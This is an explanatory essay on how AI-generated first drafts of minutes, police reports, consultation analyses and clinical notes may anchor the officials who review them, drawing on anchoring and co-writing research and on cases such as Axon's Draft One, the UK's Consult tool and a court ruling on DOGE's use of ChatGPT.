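# How AI First Drafts Shape What Institutions Record and Remember

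## First drafts, anchoring and the official record

Officials in councils, hospitals and police forces increasingly use software that records a meeting or interview, transcribes it and produces minutes, a case note or a report. The first draft is this complete text, produced before the official has written anything. The unaided version is what the same official would have written without it. In editorial review, the official reads, corrects and approves the draft, which then joins the official record that the institution keeps and later relies on. It is an open question how close editorial review brings the text to the unaided version, and whether the official's own views and memory of the event drift towards the draft.

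In an invented example, a council committee of seven discusses moving a small branch library into a community centre. Five members like the plan. Two object that nobody has asked the library's older users how they would get to the new site. Nobody dissents when the chair closes the item by telling staff to keep preparing the move and to report back on transport in a month, when the committee will take its final vote.

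One draft of the minute reads, "The committee agreed to proceed, subject to concerns about transport." Another reads, "Library move: deferred after two members objected over transport." Both match the recording, because the chair told staff to carry on and the committee put off its vote. But a resident who reads the first will probably conclude that the library will move, while one who reads the second will probably think there is still time to object.

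An editor who receives the "agreed to proceed" draft could look for four different things to correct.

| Kind of correction | Example | How the editor would notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "Concerns" is vague, and "worries about bus routes" would be plainer | By reading the sentence |
| Facts | None is wrong here, but "voted to proceed" would be an error, since the committee has not yet voted | By checking the recording, or from memory |
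| Omissions | The chair's request for a report on transport is missing | By recalling or searching for something that is not on the page |
| Framing | The item appears as a go-ahead with reservations, and the objectors have become "concerns" | By having another accurate account in mind |

Framing here means the choice of what a text puts first, leaves out, names and presents as settled, apart from whether its facts are correct. Omission is one way to frame, but restoring what was left out may not change the framing. The "agreed to proceed" draft still reads as a go-ahead after an editor adds the chair's request. An editor can use the recording to settle a dispute about facts and, with patience, to find omissions, but not to choose between two faithful accounts.

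Such differences can change what readers decide. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated a classic experiment as part of a large project that retested psychological findings on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. The certain programme was described as saving 200 people in one version and as resulting in 400 deaths in the other, which is the same outcome. As in the original experiment, people chose the certain programme more often when it was described in terms of lives saved.

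### How software makes the draft

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes, stage by stage, how ambient scribes record a conversation between clinician and patient and draft the clinician's note. Tools for minutes and case notes work in much the same order.

A microphone captures the sound and the device converts it into numbers. Anything nobody says aloud is lost at this step. Kuhn gives the examples of gestures, observations the clinician doesn't mention, and unspoken reasoning. In the library meeting, what is lost might be the silence after the chair asks whether everyone is content.

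Speech recognition software then produces a transcript by finding the words that most probably match the sounds, and further processing assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. The transcript can have the right words but attribute them to the wrong person. Kuhn describes how a clinician's question can end up in the note as something the patient reported.

A language model writes the draft from the transcript and from instructions about format, often a template with set headings. It works by repeatedly predicting a likely continuation of the text, and the result tends to read smoothly whether or not the content is right. The template also affects what the draft says. If a committee only partly reached a decision, a model filling in a "Decision" heading will still tend to write something like "agreed to proceed" or "deferred".

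Each stage uses only the output of the previous stage, not the meeting itself. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribe products in which omissions made up roughly three quarters of all errors. Kuhn adds that omissions may be harder to spot than wrong insertions, because nothing on the page shows what is missing.

Officials usually start work on a record only after software has drafted it. Local Transcribe, a tool that the UK's Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) is developing for council housing officers, records, transcribes and summarises conversations and drafts case notes. According to MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), no AI-generated text should reach a case record until an officer has reviewed it. With Draft One, which turns audio from police body cameras into incident reports, the officer also comes in after the software has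 produced a draft. Bussewitz (2026) reported in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* that AI notetakers can deliver the key points of an hour-long video meeting, with a list of tasks, seconds after it ends. Few officials will have composed their own account by then.

### Anchoring

The worry about this order of work rests on anchoring, a psychological effect in which a starting value or text pulls on a later judgment even when the person adjusts away from it. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) described the best-known experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate percentages, including the share of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether the true figure was higher or lower than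 that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 for the group that started from 10 and 45 for the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

A ratio known as the anchoring index puts a size on the pull. It divides the distance between the two groups' median estimates by the distance between the two anchors:

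(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that both groups gave the same median answer, and an index of 1 would mean that their medians were as far apart as the anchors, as they would be if everyone repeated the number on the wheel. The index of 0.36 means that the gap between the medians was a little over a third of the gap between the two arbitrary anchors.

The index compares the two anchored groups with each other, so it doesn't show what people would have answered without an anchor. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) therefore added a calibration group that made its estimates with no anchor, and set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a review on the discussion site LessWrong, gives their results for the length of the Mississippi. The median guess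 was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after an anchor of 70, and 1,500 after an anchor of 2,000, for an index of about 0.62. Similarly, measuring how far a first draft moved its writer requires a version written without AI help.

A less famous experiment in the 1974 article is more like the library minutes, because both groups of students had the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

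Later researchers have reproduced anchoring easily in some forms but not in others. Klein and colleagues used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions, including the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, rather than repeating the wheel experiment. They found clear anchoring on all four and reported a larger effect size than the original. The LessWrong review compared the raw estimates and found smaller gaps between groups than in the original 1995 study, so the larger effect size may reflect a different calculation. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 898 people. Anchoring was strong in the two that used the classical format, mixed when people answered on a visual scale, and absent when they chose between two options. The mechanism remains in dispute.

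Numbers that merely happen to be in view seem to have little effect on people's judgments. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to reproduce such an effect. In the larger one it was 0.04 standard deviations, against 0.30 in the original. The other, by Shanks and colleagues in 2020, did find robust standard anchoring, and FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring* records their conclusion that anchoring requires a person to think explicitly about the anchor. Results for visibly random numbers are also mixed. The LessWrong review describes two experiments on prices in which researchers rolled dice in front of participants and found no anchoring.

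An official editing a draft thinks about it explicitly, sentence by sentence, and anchoring has proved most reliable when people consider the anchor explicitly. The comparison with the wheel is otherwise loose, because the wheel carries no information about the United Nations. A draft made from a recording contains a great deal of information about the meeting, so an editor has good reason to rely on it. The LessWrong review similarly notes that people in experiments may treat an anchor as a hint, and that their estimates would improve if the anchors were closer to the truth. It also notes that anchoring was large for the number of babies born per day in the United States, which most people know nothing about, and small for the distance from San Francisco to New York. An official who sat through the meeting knows more about the subject than someone guessing a river's length, which might weaken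 the effect.

An anchoring index for minutes would also need an agreed way of scoring texts, because no number lies halfway between "agreed to proceed" and "deferred". The 1974 result is a reason to suspect that drafts influence their editors, but measuring any such influence would take experiments with drafts.

### Why the approved text matters

People who attended the library meeting can check the minutes against their memory, but the resident who wants to object, the member who was ill that day and the auditor who looks at the file three years later have to rely largely on the approved text. They read its framing as part of what happened.

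Errors matter more in medicine and social care. Clinicians remain responsible for the notes they sign, Kuhn writes, and an error they miss can affect later treatment decisions, billing and legal liability. The campaigning charity CARE (2026) summarised research on transcription tools in social work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. The summary described cases in which false warnings of suicidal thoughts had appeared in official records. Someone who reads such a file a year later without having met the person has little reason to doubt it. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, drew on the same research to argue that the tools could give social workers much more time with the people in their care, but could have serious consequences if staff do not review the output properly.

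### How common AI drafting is

The figures are partial, but they all point to wide and growing use. *State of the sector* (2025), a survey by England's Local Government Association (LGA), ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Of the councils that replied, 95% were using or exploring AI, and 83% were using or exploring generative AI, which writes text. "Using or exploring" is a broad category. Among the councils using or exploring AI, 84% had applied it to corporate work, which includes meeting minutes. Only a third of councils replied, and the LGA cautions against treating the results as representative.

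CARE reported in February 2026 that the Ada Lovelace Institute had counted 85 local authorities using AI transcription in social care. *AI in local government* (2026), a University of Birmingham review of 101 case studies, found that note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses. Twenty-two councils took part in a pilot of Minute, the government tool from which Local Transcribe was developed. The trade publication Local Government Lawyer reported that the government hoped Minute would speed up the work that follows planning committee meetings. MHCLG wants about 1,000 people in at least 12 councils to be using Local Transcribe by the end of the financial year.

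Gallup found that 43% of US public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, up from 17% in the spring of 2023. According to Smart Cities Dive, which reported the figures, 21% used it daily or several times a week. Gallup's examples of use include drafting routine communications and summarising long documents. These surveys measure how many people and organisations use AI, not how many records began as AI drafts.

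In December 2025 Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, gave ChatGPT another county's proposed rules on data centres and asked for a Kingsland version. It produced a draft in under a minute. According to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the chatbot wrote and edited most of the final document, and the city council passed it 3–0 less than three months later. Before the vote, one council member praised the work without knowing who had put it together.

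People who accept all of this still disagree about whether it matters. Some think review is enough, because an official who knows what happened, corrects the draft and signs it has made the text their own. Others think the draft frames the events, so even a careful editor ends up with a cleaner version of the software's account and may come to believe it. A third group holds that human-written drafts have always had this effect, since clerks, junior staff and standard forms decided what went first in the record long before language models existed.

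## The case that editing and signing are enough

A police officer who signs a report on a traffic stop was there, and a clerk who approves the minutes of a library meeting sat through it. Both can change any word of a first draft before it becomes official, and both may have to answer for the final text later to a supervisor, a councillor or a defence lawyer. People who trust editorial review think this is enough. They hold that the author of an official text is whoever endorses it, regardless of who typed it, just as a minister who reads out an aide's speech is committed to every line.

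A signature counts as endorsement only if the official knows what happened, has the power to rewrite the text, and bears the consequences of leaving a sentence in. Under those conditions, the official has decided to stand behind every sentence that remains after editing.

Defenders of review also compare the reviewed draft with what the clerk would have written unaided. A clerk who writes up three meetings after six in the evening forgets points, mixes up who said what and gives the most space to whoever spoke most clearly. That clerk might well have left out the chair's request for a report on transport. A draft that includes it improves the record, because recognising a point on the page is easier than remembering it unprompted.

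Robert Younger, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, made a claim of this sort about Draft One. According to Police1, a police news site, officers who tested the software told Younger that its drafts included statements and actions they could easily have missed when writing without it. This is weak evidence because it is a customer's testimony in a launch announcement, but a draft could plausibly remind its editor of such details. It can't remind the editor of anything it leaves out, and omissions were the most common errors in the test of medical scribes that Kuhn cites.

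### Draft One, from the camera to the signature

Axon, the American company that sells Draft One, designed the product's workflow around the officer who signs the report. Its 2025 product sheet, *Draft One*, describes most of the steps. The officer's body camera uploads its audio over the mobile network, and software transcribes it. The officer can add context by typing or speaking, for instance to describe something the microphone didn't pick up. A language model then writes a narrative from the transcript and any additions, and the draft is ready within five minutes of the end of the incident. Axon says it has turned the model's "creativity" off to prevent speculation.

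The model is supposed to leave a bracketed gap where it lacks a detail that the report seems to need. Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) gives a sample in which an Officer John Smith stops a silver Toyota for speeding in a school zone. The draft supplies the time, junction, number plate and speed limit, and includes a prompt for Smith to insert how he determined the car's speed, which he knows but the recording may not reveal.

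The officer reads the draft next to the transcript and the video, edits it, and fills in or removes each gap. Before using the text, the officer signs a statement. According to the digital rights group EFF (2025), which studied Axon's manuals and police records, the statement acknowledges the use of Draft One and confirms that the officer has made the edits needed to match their own recollection. The officer then moves the text into the department's records system, and Draft One does not keep the original draft.

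Axon defends this process on a page of answers for customers, saying that narratives "cannot be submitted without officer review, editing and approval". In *Reporting Live*, an interview on the trade site Officer.com, the company's representative said, "The officer is in control the entire time." The representative also described an optional feature that plants obvious errors in a draft, which the officer must remove before submitting it.

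The gaps show how a draft can prompt an officer to write down something they might have forgotten, but they only appear where the model has nothing to write. In Axon's sample, the sentence after the gap about speed reads, "The driver acknowledged the infraction and expressed unawareness of the speed limit." It has no bracket, although "acknowledged the infraction" is a characterisation that could matter in court. EFF asks whether a draft might treat "yeah", said throughout a conversation just to show that someone is listening, as agreement or a confession. To change the phrase in the sample, Smith would have to remember the exchange well and notice that the wording goes further than the driver did.

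Critics doubt that officers will read so closely. The ACLU (2024), an American civil liberties organisation, wrote that officers would carefully review every draft in an ideal world, but that the real question is how many errors will get into reports. EFF notes that officers can quickly delete the gaps in a draft instead of filling them. It also found that a software bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, prosecutors decided not to accept police narratives written with AI help.

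Police in Boulder, Colorado, have had a better experience. Police chief Stephen Redfearn has seen no problems since the department adopted Draft One in January 2024, according to the COPS Office, the US Justice Department's community policing office. City of Boulder guidance acknowledges that drafts can contain mistakes and relies on officers to review them and sign off. Redfearn's account is reassuring about errors that somebody noticed, but it doesn't show whether a report that reads well and contains no false statement gives the driver's words a slightly different weight than Smith would have given them.

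### Consult and its 22 hours of checks

Reviewers of public consultations can check the software's work against the original responses, though they have no memory of an event to compare it with. The UK government's in-house AI team, the Incubator for AI, built a tool called Consult to analyse these responses, and its *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool works. Consult proposes a list of common themes in the answers to each question. The policy team running the consultation then adds, edits or removes themes and signs off the list. A language model assigns each response to one or more of the approved themes, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme came up.

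Consult's best-known use was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reported that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Twenty-two hours is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read every response.

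About 48,000 of the 50,114 responses came through four organised campaigns, one of which used a single template (Independent Water Commission, 2025). The Commission compared Consult's output with human reviewers' on a sample, and its policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities. The reviewers were vouching for a method and a sample of its results, whereas an officer's signature vouches for a single report.

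The government measured the match with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score falls when the software assigns a theme the reviewer rejects or misses one the reviewer includes. If Consult gives a response themes A and B, and the reviewer gives it A, B and C, the score is 0.8. On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of experts and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. In an earlier trial on a Scottish Government consultation about cosmetic procedures, French, Ryall and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 0.76 and a ranking of themes almost identical to the experts' ranking.

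An evaluation of Consult for the Department for Work and Pensions covered 87,738 responses and used 125 reviewers. Reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked, and they left the ticks unchanged for 73% of responses. Pairs of reviewers working separately on the same responses ended up with identical themes 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process. These are good results, but whether they support the case for review depends on how much seeing Consult's themes first influenced the reviewers.

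The comparison is weaker than it looks because both reviewers in each pair started from Consult's answer. Suppose each reviewer independently leaves a set of ticks unchanged 73% of the time. Both would then leave the same set unchanged about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73), and they would match on the rest only when they made the same change. Two people who edit a draft lightly, and in different ways, will end up closer to the draft than to each other. The result is good evidence that Consult made few errors obvious enough for every reviewer to correct, but it doesn't show which themes the reviewers would have chosen if they had read the responses without any ticks.

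The Department for Transport tested a similar tool in two ways, according to its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (2025). One test was blind and compared the tool's themes with datasets that people had analysed. In the other, reviewers could see and amend the tool's work during a live consultation. The department judged the tool accurate. The blind test provides better evidence that reviewers who agree with the software would have reached the same answer without it.

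Even a blind test of the sorting does not test the list of themes, where most of the framing happens. Officials will find the concerns that the list names. Consult's designers sensibly put a sign-off at this step, but the policy team still starts from the software's list. Reviewers for the Department for Work and Pensions marked only 4.5% of responses as fitting none of the themes. That suggests the list covered the responses well, but a response can fit a theme that the reviewer would have named or divided differently.

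### What law and scholarship ask of the reviewer

A May 2026 US court ruling shows what happens when someone signs something without reviewing it. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government over the cancellation of more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and culture.

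Justin Fox, who worked for the cost-cutting body DOGE, pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Fox did not define the term. The answers went into spreadsheets as reasons for cancellation. A grant to a whaling museum made the list because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience.

The agency's acting chair, Michael McDonald, received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written the reasons. McDonald objected to some of the cancellations, but DOGE overruled the objections. DOGE staff then drafted the termination letters and typed McDonald's name at the bottom. In a deposition, McDonald claimed to have made the final decisions but could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon called the signature "a fig leaf" and concluded that someone who cannot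 explain such choices does not exercise meaningful decision-making authority.

McMahon also found no evidence that DOGE staff had done "any meaningful review" of the chatbot's reasons. The government could not produce one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's reason and spared the grant. Its lawyers attributed any bias in the classifications to ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

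The case differs greatly from that of a clerk correcting minutes. McMahon decided it on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, and set no general standard for reviewing AI drafts. McDonald had no power to change the lists and did not know how DOGE had made them, so defenders of review could fairly say that none of their conditions were met. The ruling also supports part of their argument, since it treats officials who adopt a machine's text as responsible for it. But these officials had barely checked the text, so responsibility for a document is poor evidence that the signer's own judgment shaped it.

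In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), Ascher drew the lesson that language models are tools, and that agencies should use them only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully check the work. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, had already proposed how to do this in federal rulemaking, where agencies draft regulations and must respond to significant public comments. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) recommends that agencies treat a model's output like a junior employee's work, which a manager has to engage with before adopting it. It also recommends that agencies generate no more text than their staff can properly evaluate, give riskier tasks more senior review, and show reviewers the prompts behind a draft so that they can tell whether someone steered it.

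Ascher's most demanding proposal is that agencies should not use a model where checking its answer would take as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits all relevant precedent. By this test, the case for reviewing drafted minutes depends heavily on the official having been at the meeting. Checking a draft fully against a two-hour recording takes at least two hours, which is probably longer than writing the minute by hand. An official who remembers the meeting can check the draft quickly enough for the review to be worth doing. A reviewer who wasn't there, or no longer remembers it well, has a much weaker claim to have verified the draft.

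Ascher presents these as provisional good practice, not as rules that courts should enforce, and accepts that review could become a rubber stamp even when staff have time. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its mistakes. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British research body that studies Parliament, made a similar point about Consult in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). She said that people still have to check whether the themes are accurate, and that governments should disclose when and how they use such tools.

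### What the view has to show

The clerk at the library meeting could honestly sign either "agreed to proceed" or "deferred". If the clerk would approve whichever version the software drafted, the wording that the resident reads depends on the software. Some defenders will reply that either minute is acceptable, since both are true. That is a reasonable position on who should answer for the minute, but defenders who take it give up the stronger claim that an edited draft is still the official's own account of the meeting.

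To keep the stronger claim, those who think editing and signing are enough need evidence that reviewers catch missing points and slanted descriptions that no bracket marks, as well as wrong names and dates. They also need evidence that the same people would have reached the same account without a draft. The wording would differ anyway, since minutes vary from clerk to clerk, and even one clerk would write them differently on another evening. A fair test would measure whether edited drafts differ from unaided versions more than unaided versions differ from one another, and whether those differences tend to follow the draft.

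## The case that the draft sets the frame

Some people expect edited drafts to fail that test. They think the signed text will still follow the software's account.

Careless review could also produce this result, and more time or better training might prevent it. The stronger version of the case is that the draft sets the frame even for conscientious editors who were at the meeting. It draws on research into anchoring and into co-writing, in which a person composes text while an AI system suggests words or sentences.

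### Stopping at the first acceptable wording

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as adjustment that stops too early. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) proposes that this happens because people stop once they reach a value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to search for a better one. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and move up. If any year from 1783 to 1795 sounds possible, they will probably stop near 1783. If they instead start from Washington's death in 1799 and move down, they will probably stop near 1795.

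A clerk could edit a minute in the same way, stopping once the wording is fair. If the draft says "agreed to proceed, subject to concerns about transport", the clerk adds the chair's request for a report and stops. If it says "deferred after two members objected", the clerk adds that staff will keep preparing the move and stops. The more wordings the clerk would accept, the further apart the two minutes can remain. If the draft is acceptable when it arrives, the clerk has no reason to change it.

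Psychologists disagree about whether people adjust from a starting point, or anchor, that someone else supplies, such as an AI draft. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), Epley and Gilovich found that people describing their reasoning mentioned adjustment only from anchors they had thought of themselves. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson argued that people adjust from supplied anchors too, but often don't know which way to go. For example, someone who knows nothing about buffalo hair might consider the figure 500,000 and guess that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. If they then learn that accuracy will earn money, they may worry that they have already gone too far. In the experiments, motivating people to be accurate moved them further from the anchor only when they were sure of the direction.

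If that also applies to text, telling a clerk to review carefully will do little unless the clerk suspects a particular slant. A clerk who knows that the software tends to turn tentative decisions into firm ones knows which way to correct.

Extra time may not help much either. If people adjust step by step, those with longer to think should end up further from the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate the lengths of rivers after a hint that was about half or double the true figure. Anchoring was not significantly stronger in a group given about two minutes than in a group with no time limit, and time made no detectable difference in the other three experiments. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate parts of the 2006 paper. The first found evidence against the idea that warning people helps them adjust. The second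 team found that anchoring was robust but advised caution about the factors that supposedly weaken it.

### Remembering what fits the draft

A rival theory, selective accessibility, concerns what people call to mind. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack explain that someone asked whether African countries make up more or less than 65% of the United Nations first considers whether the figure might be 65%. Facts that fit, such as the size of the continent, come to mind and are then the easiest to use for the person's own estimate. In one experiment, participants compared the average price of a German car with either 40,000 or 20,000 marks, then had to recognise words as quickly as they could. Those given the high figure were faster with words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", while those given the low figure were faster with words such as "VW".

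This would be a problem for editorial review, which relies on the official's memory as an independent check. A clerk who reads "agreed to proceed" may remember the five members who liked the plan and the chair telling staff to carry on, while one who reads "deferred" may remember the two objectors and the postponed vote. All of these memories are accurate, so either clerk could find that the draft matches what they remember and sign it in good conscience.

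Experience in the job doesn't seem to remove anchoring. Mussweiler and colleagues describe a study in which trial judges, with more than 15 years' experience on average, considered a rape case where the prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Judges given the higher demand set sentences almost eight months longer, although the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. Dividing that gap by the 22 months between the demands gives an anchoring index of about 0.35, close to the figure for the wheel of fortune. The judges' task is closer to an official's than a guess about the United Nations is, because the judges had facts to weigh and were trained to weigh them. Mussweiler and colleagues also report that anchoring can last a week, and that warning people about it, even about its direction, did not reduce it. The finding on warnings is hard to reconcile with the work of Simmons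 and colleagues on direction.

Röseler and colleagues regard the theory of selective accessibility as falsified, citing work by other researchers from 2019 and 2021. The sentencing result doesn't depend on the theory, but the account of the clerk's memories does, so that account is only a possibility.

### Reading in place of recalling

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest look at what happens while people write. The researchers asked 19 people in the US and UK to write an opinion piece on whether social media is good for society. Whenever a writer paused for a second or two, an assistant based on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggested a continuation at the cursor. The researchers had instructed the assistant to be positive about social media with some writers and critical with others. Straight afterwards, each writer watched a replay of the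 session while an interviewer paused it to ask what they had been thinking.

The writers began with their own memories and knowledge. One thought of a wife who had lost friends in political fights on social media. Then the suggestions started to appear, and the same writer said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Bhat and colleagues describe this as a move from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this suggestion?"

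Agreeing takes less effort than composing, and people can agree with much that they would never have said. Some writers accepted the assistant's sentences because nothing in them contradicted their own argument. One, who had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, took up the assistant's points about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Most people would also say that "deferred" wasn't wrong as an account of the library item.

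Bhat and colleagues found that writers edited the AI suggestions they accepted but often kept the framing. Writers shortened sentences, swapped in words they use more often and added examples from their own lives. One writer, unsure whether the benefits of social media outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society", but the sentence still praised social media.

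To look for the same pattern on a larger scale, they analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from a similar experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which had also reported shifts in writers' opinions. People wrote without AI in 462 sessions and with a positive or critical assistant in the rest. A language model sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Compared with people writing alone, those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. People who wrote with AI also covered a narrower range of topics.

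When a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. Part of this comes from text that writers accepted from the assistant, which made up about 31% of their essays on average. But when the researchers counted only what people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If one writer in five would otherwise have raised a topic, multiplying the odds by 3.97 brings that share to about half, and multiplying them by 1.65 brings it to about 29%.

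These odds don't prove that the suggestions caused the topics. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone already starting to write about addiction would have seen more suggestions about it. Bhat and colleagues say their work is not strictly causal. The differences between the groups are harder to explain this way, because writers with a positive assistant and writers with a critical one had the same task but wrote about different things.

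An official correcting minutes works under quite different conditions. GPT-3 is an old model, and the researchers made the assistant opinionated on purpose so that its influence would be easier to see. They say their strongest conclusions apply to such systems, and software for minutes isn't instructed to take sides. The suggestions also interrupted writers mid-sentence, which a finished draft doesn't do. But a clerk who opens a finished draft has even less chance to form a thought first, because the whole account is already there.

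The most important difference is probably that the writers were giving opinions, while a clerk is recalling a meeting. But memory of a recent experience may protect people less than one would hope. In *What have I just done?* (Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz, 2015), students walked up 23 stairs and then estimated how many they had climbed. Those first asked whether it was more or less than 35 gave an average answer of 28, those asked about 11 averaged about 20, and those given no anchor averaged 23. In another of the paper's experiments, anchors moved people's judgments of their own behaviour as much as their judgments of other people's. However, few people count stairs as they climb, whereas a clerk is at a committee meeting to notice what the committee decides.

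### What the page leaves out

The phrase "concerns about transport" would not remind a clerk of what the objectors said. Recent evidence complicates what looks like the clearest weakness of review.

Estimates of how often AI scribes leave things out depend heavily on the counting method. *One note in three* (2026), which counted errors in notes from three scribes already in use, found a much smaller share of omissions than the simulated test that Kuhn cites. Its checking process upheld 6.1% of suspected omissions, against 24.6% of suspected fabrications. One reason may be that a missing detail counts as an error only if someone judges that it belonged in the note, while an invented symptom is always an error.

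Human reviewers may not be worse at noticing omissions than other errors, either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only about a quarter to a third of each, which is a poor result for review in general.

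The argument is stronger for omissions that no rule or checklist covers. A doctor knows that a message about a new medicine should mention its main risks, and can notice when it doesn't. A clerk has no similar reason to expect the minutes to explain why two members objected. If the minutes read well without the explanation, nothing prompts the clerk to notice that it is missing.

### Feeling in control

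The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study generally felt in charge of their essays. One noticed that they had drifted from a neutral position but didn't mind: "I always thought that if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another said the assistant had no influence because they had turned down some of its suggestions. Two came to trust the assistant after the first few sentences and then accepted suggestions without reading all of them.

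The writers had the final say, but only over the sentences they saw. Bhat and colleagues compare this with newspapers, which may have limited influence over what people think but a good deal over what they think about. An official who feels in control could lose the motive to look further. After striking out two sentences and rewriting a third, the official has evidence of their own independence and may not ask what other account the software could have produced.

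Studies of other kinds of writing hint at this. Most participants in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) saw the AI as a source of first drafts that they would refine, often to make the text sound like their own voice, but the study still found substantial anchoring on the AI's text. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), academics made smaller edits to AI-written abstracts than to human-written ones, yet were more confident in their edits to the AI text when they didn't know its source. That confidence may have been justified if the AI abstracts needed less work.

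### Lawyers, doctors and police

People in several professions have reached versions of this view from their own practice. Martin (2026), who runs the legal AI company LawDroid and teaches law, calls it the "First Draft Trap" in *When AI quietly hijacks legal judgment*. Martin writes that "editing, no matter how rigorous, is not the same as thinking," and argues that a lawyer who starts from an AI draft has also accepted its theory of the case, usually without considering another.

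Martin relies on the wheel-of-fortune experiment, which is weak support for a claim about legal documents. Martin's point about alternatives is better. A brief can be accurate and well organised and still make the wrong argument for a particular judge, so Martin recommends that lawyers ask the software for several framings before it drafts anything.

Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods, who work in the medical humanities, are concerned about what ambient scribes do to the patient's story. In the medical journal *The Lancet*, they call the scribes "narrative technologies", meaning that the tools select, filter, summarise and reword what happens in a consultation. According to Durham University, where Woods works, they argue that a scribe functions more like another clinician in the room than like a stenographer. They also say that scribes often reshape the story with little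 oversight, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?*

Suppose a patient says that her headaches began when she moved to night shifts, and that she is frightened because her father died of a stroke. The AI scribe writes, "Three-month history of headaches. Family history of stroke." The doctor checks both statements and signs. The note is accurate and medically useful, but it records her father's stroke only as a risk factor and leaves out her fear and her own explanation for the headaches. Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods worry about such omissions because patients' emotions, circumstances and ideas about their illness often matter to decisions about care. Doctors were leaving these things out of their notes long before AI scribes existed, so the example alone doesn't show that the software makes the problem worse.

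The evidence in medicine is also thin. Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods call for long-term research into how AI-generated records shape the way clinicians and patients understand illness. A University of Edinburgh review of how health services are introducing ambient scribes screened 1,333 search results and included 27 articles, but only 13 of the 27 were empirical studies (Medical Economics, 2026). SelectScience's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences, study finds* quotes a warning from the same project of "real risks that the patients' stories are lost".

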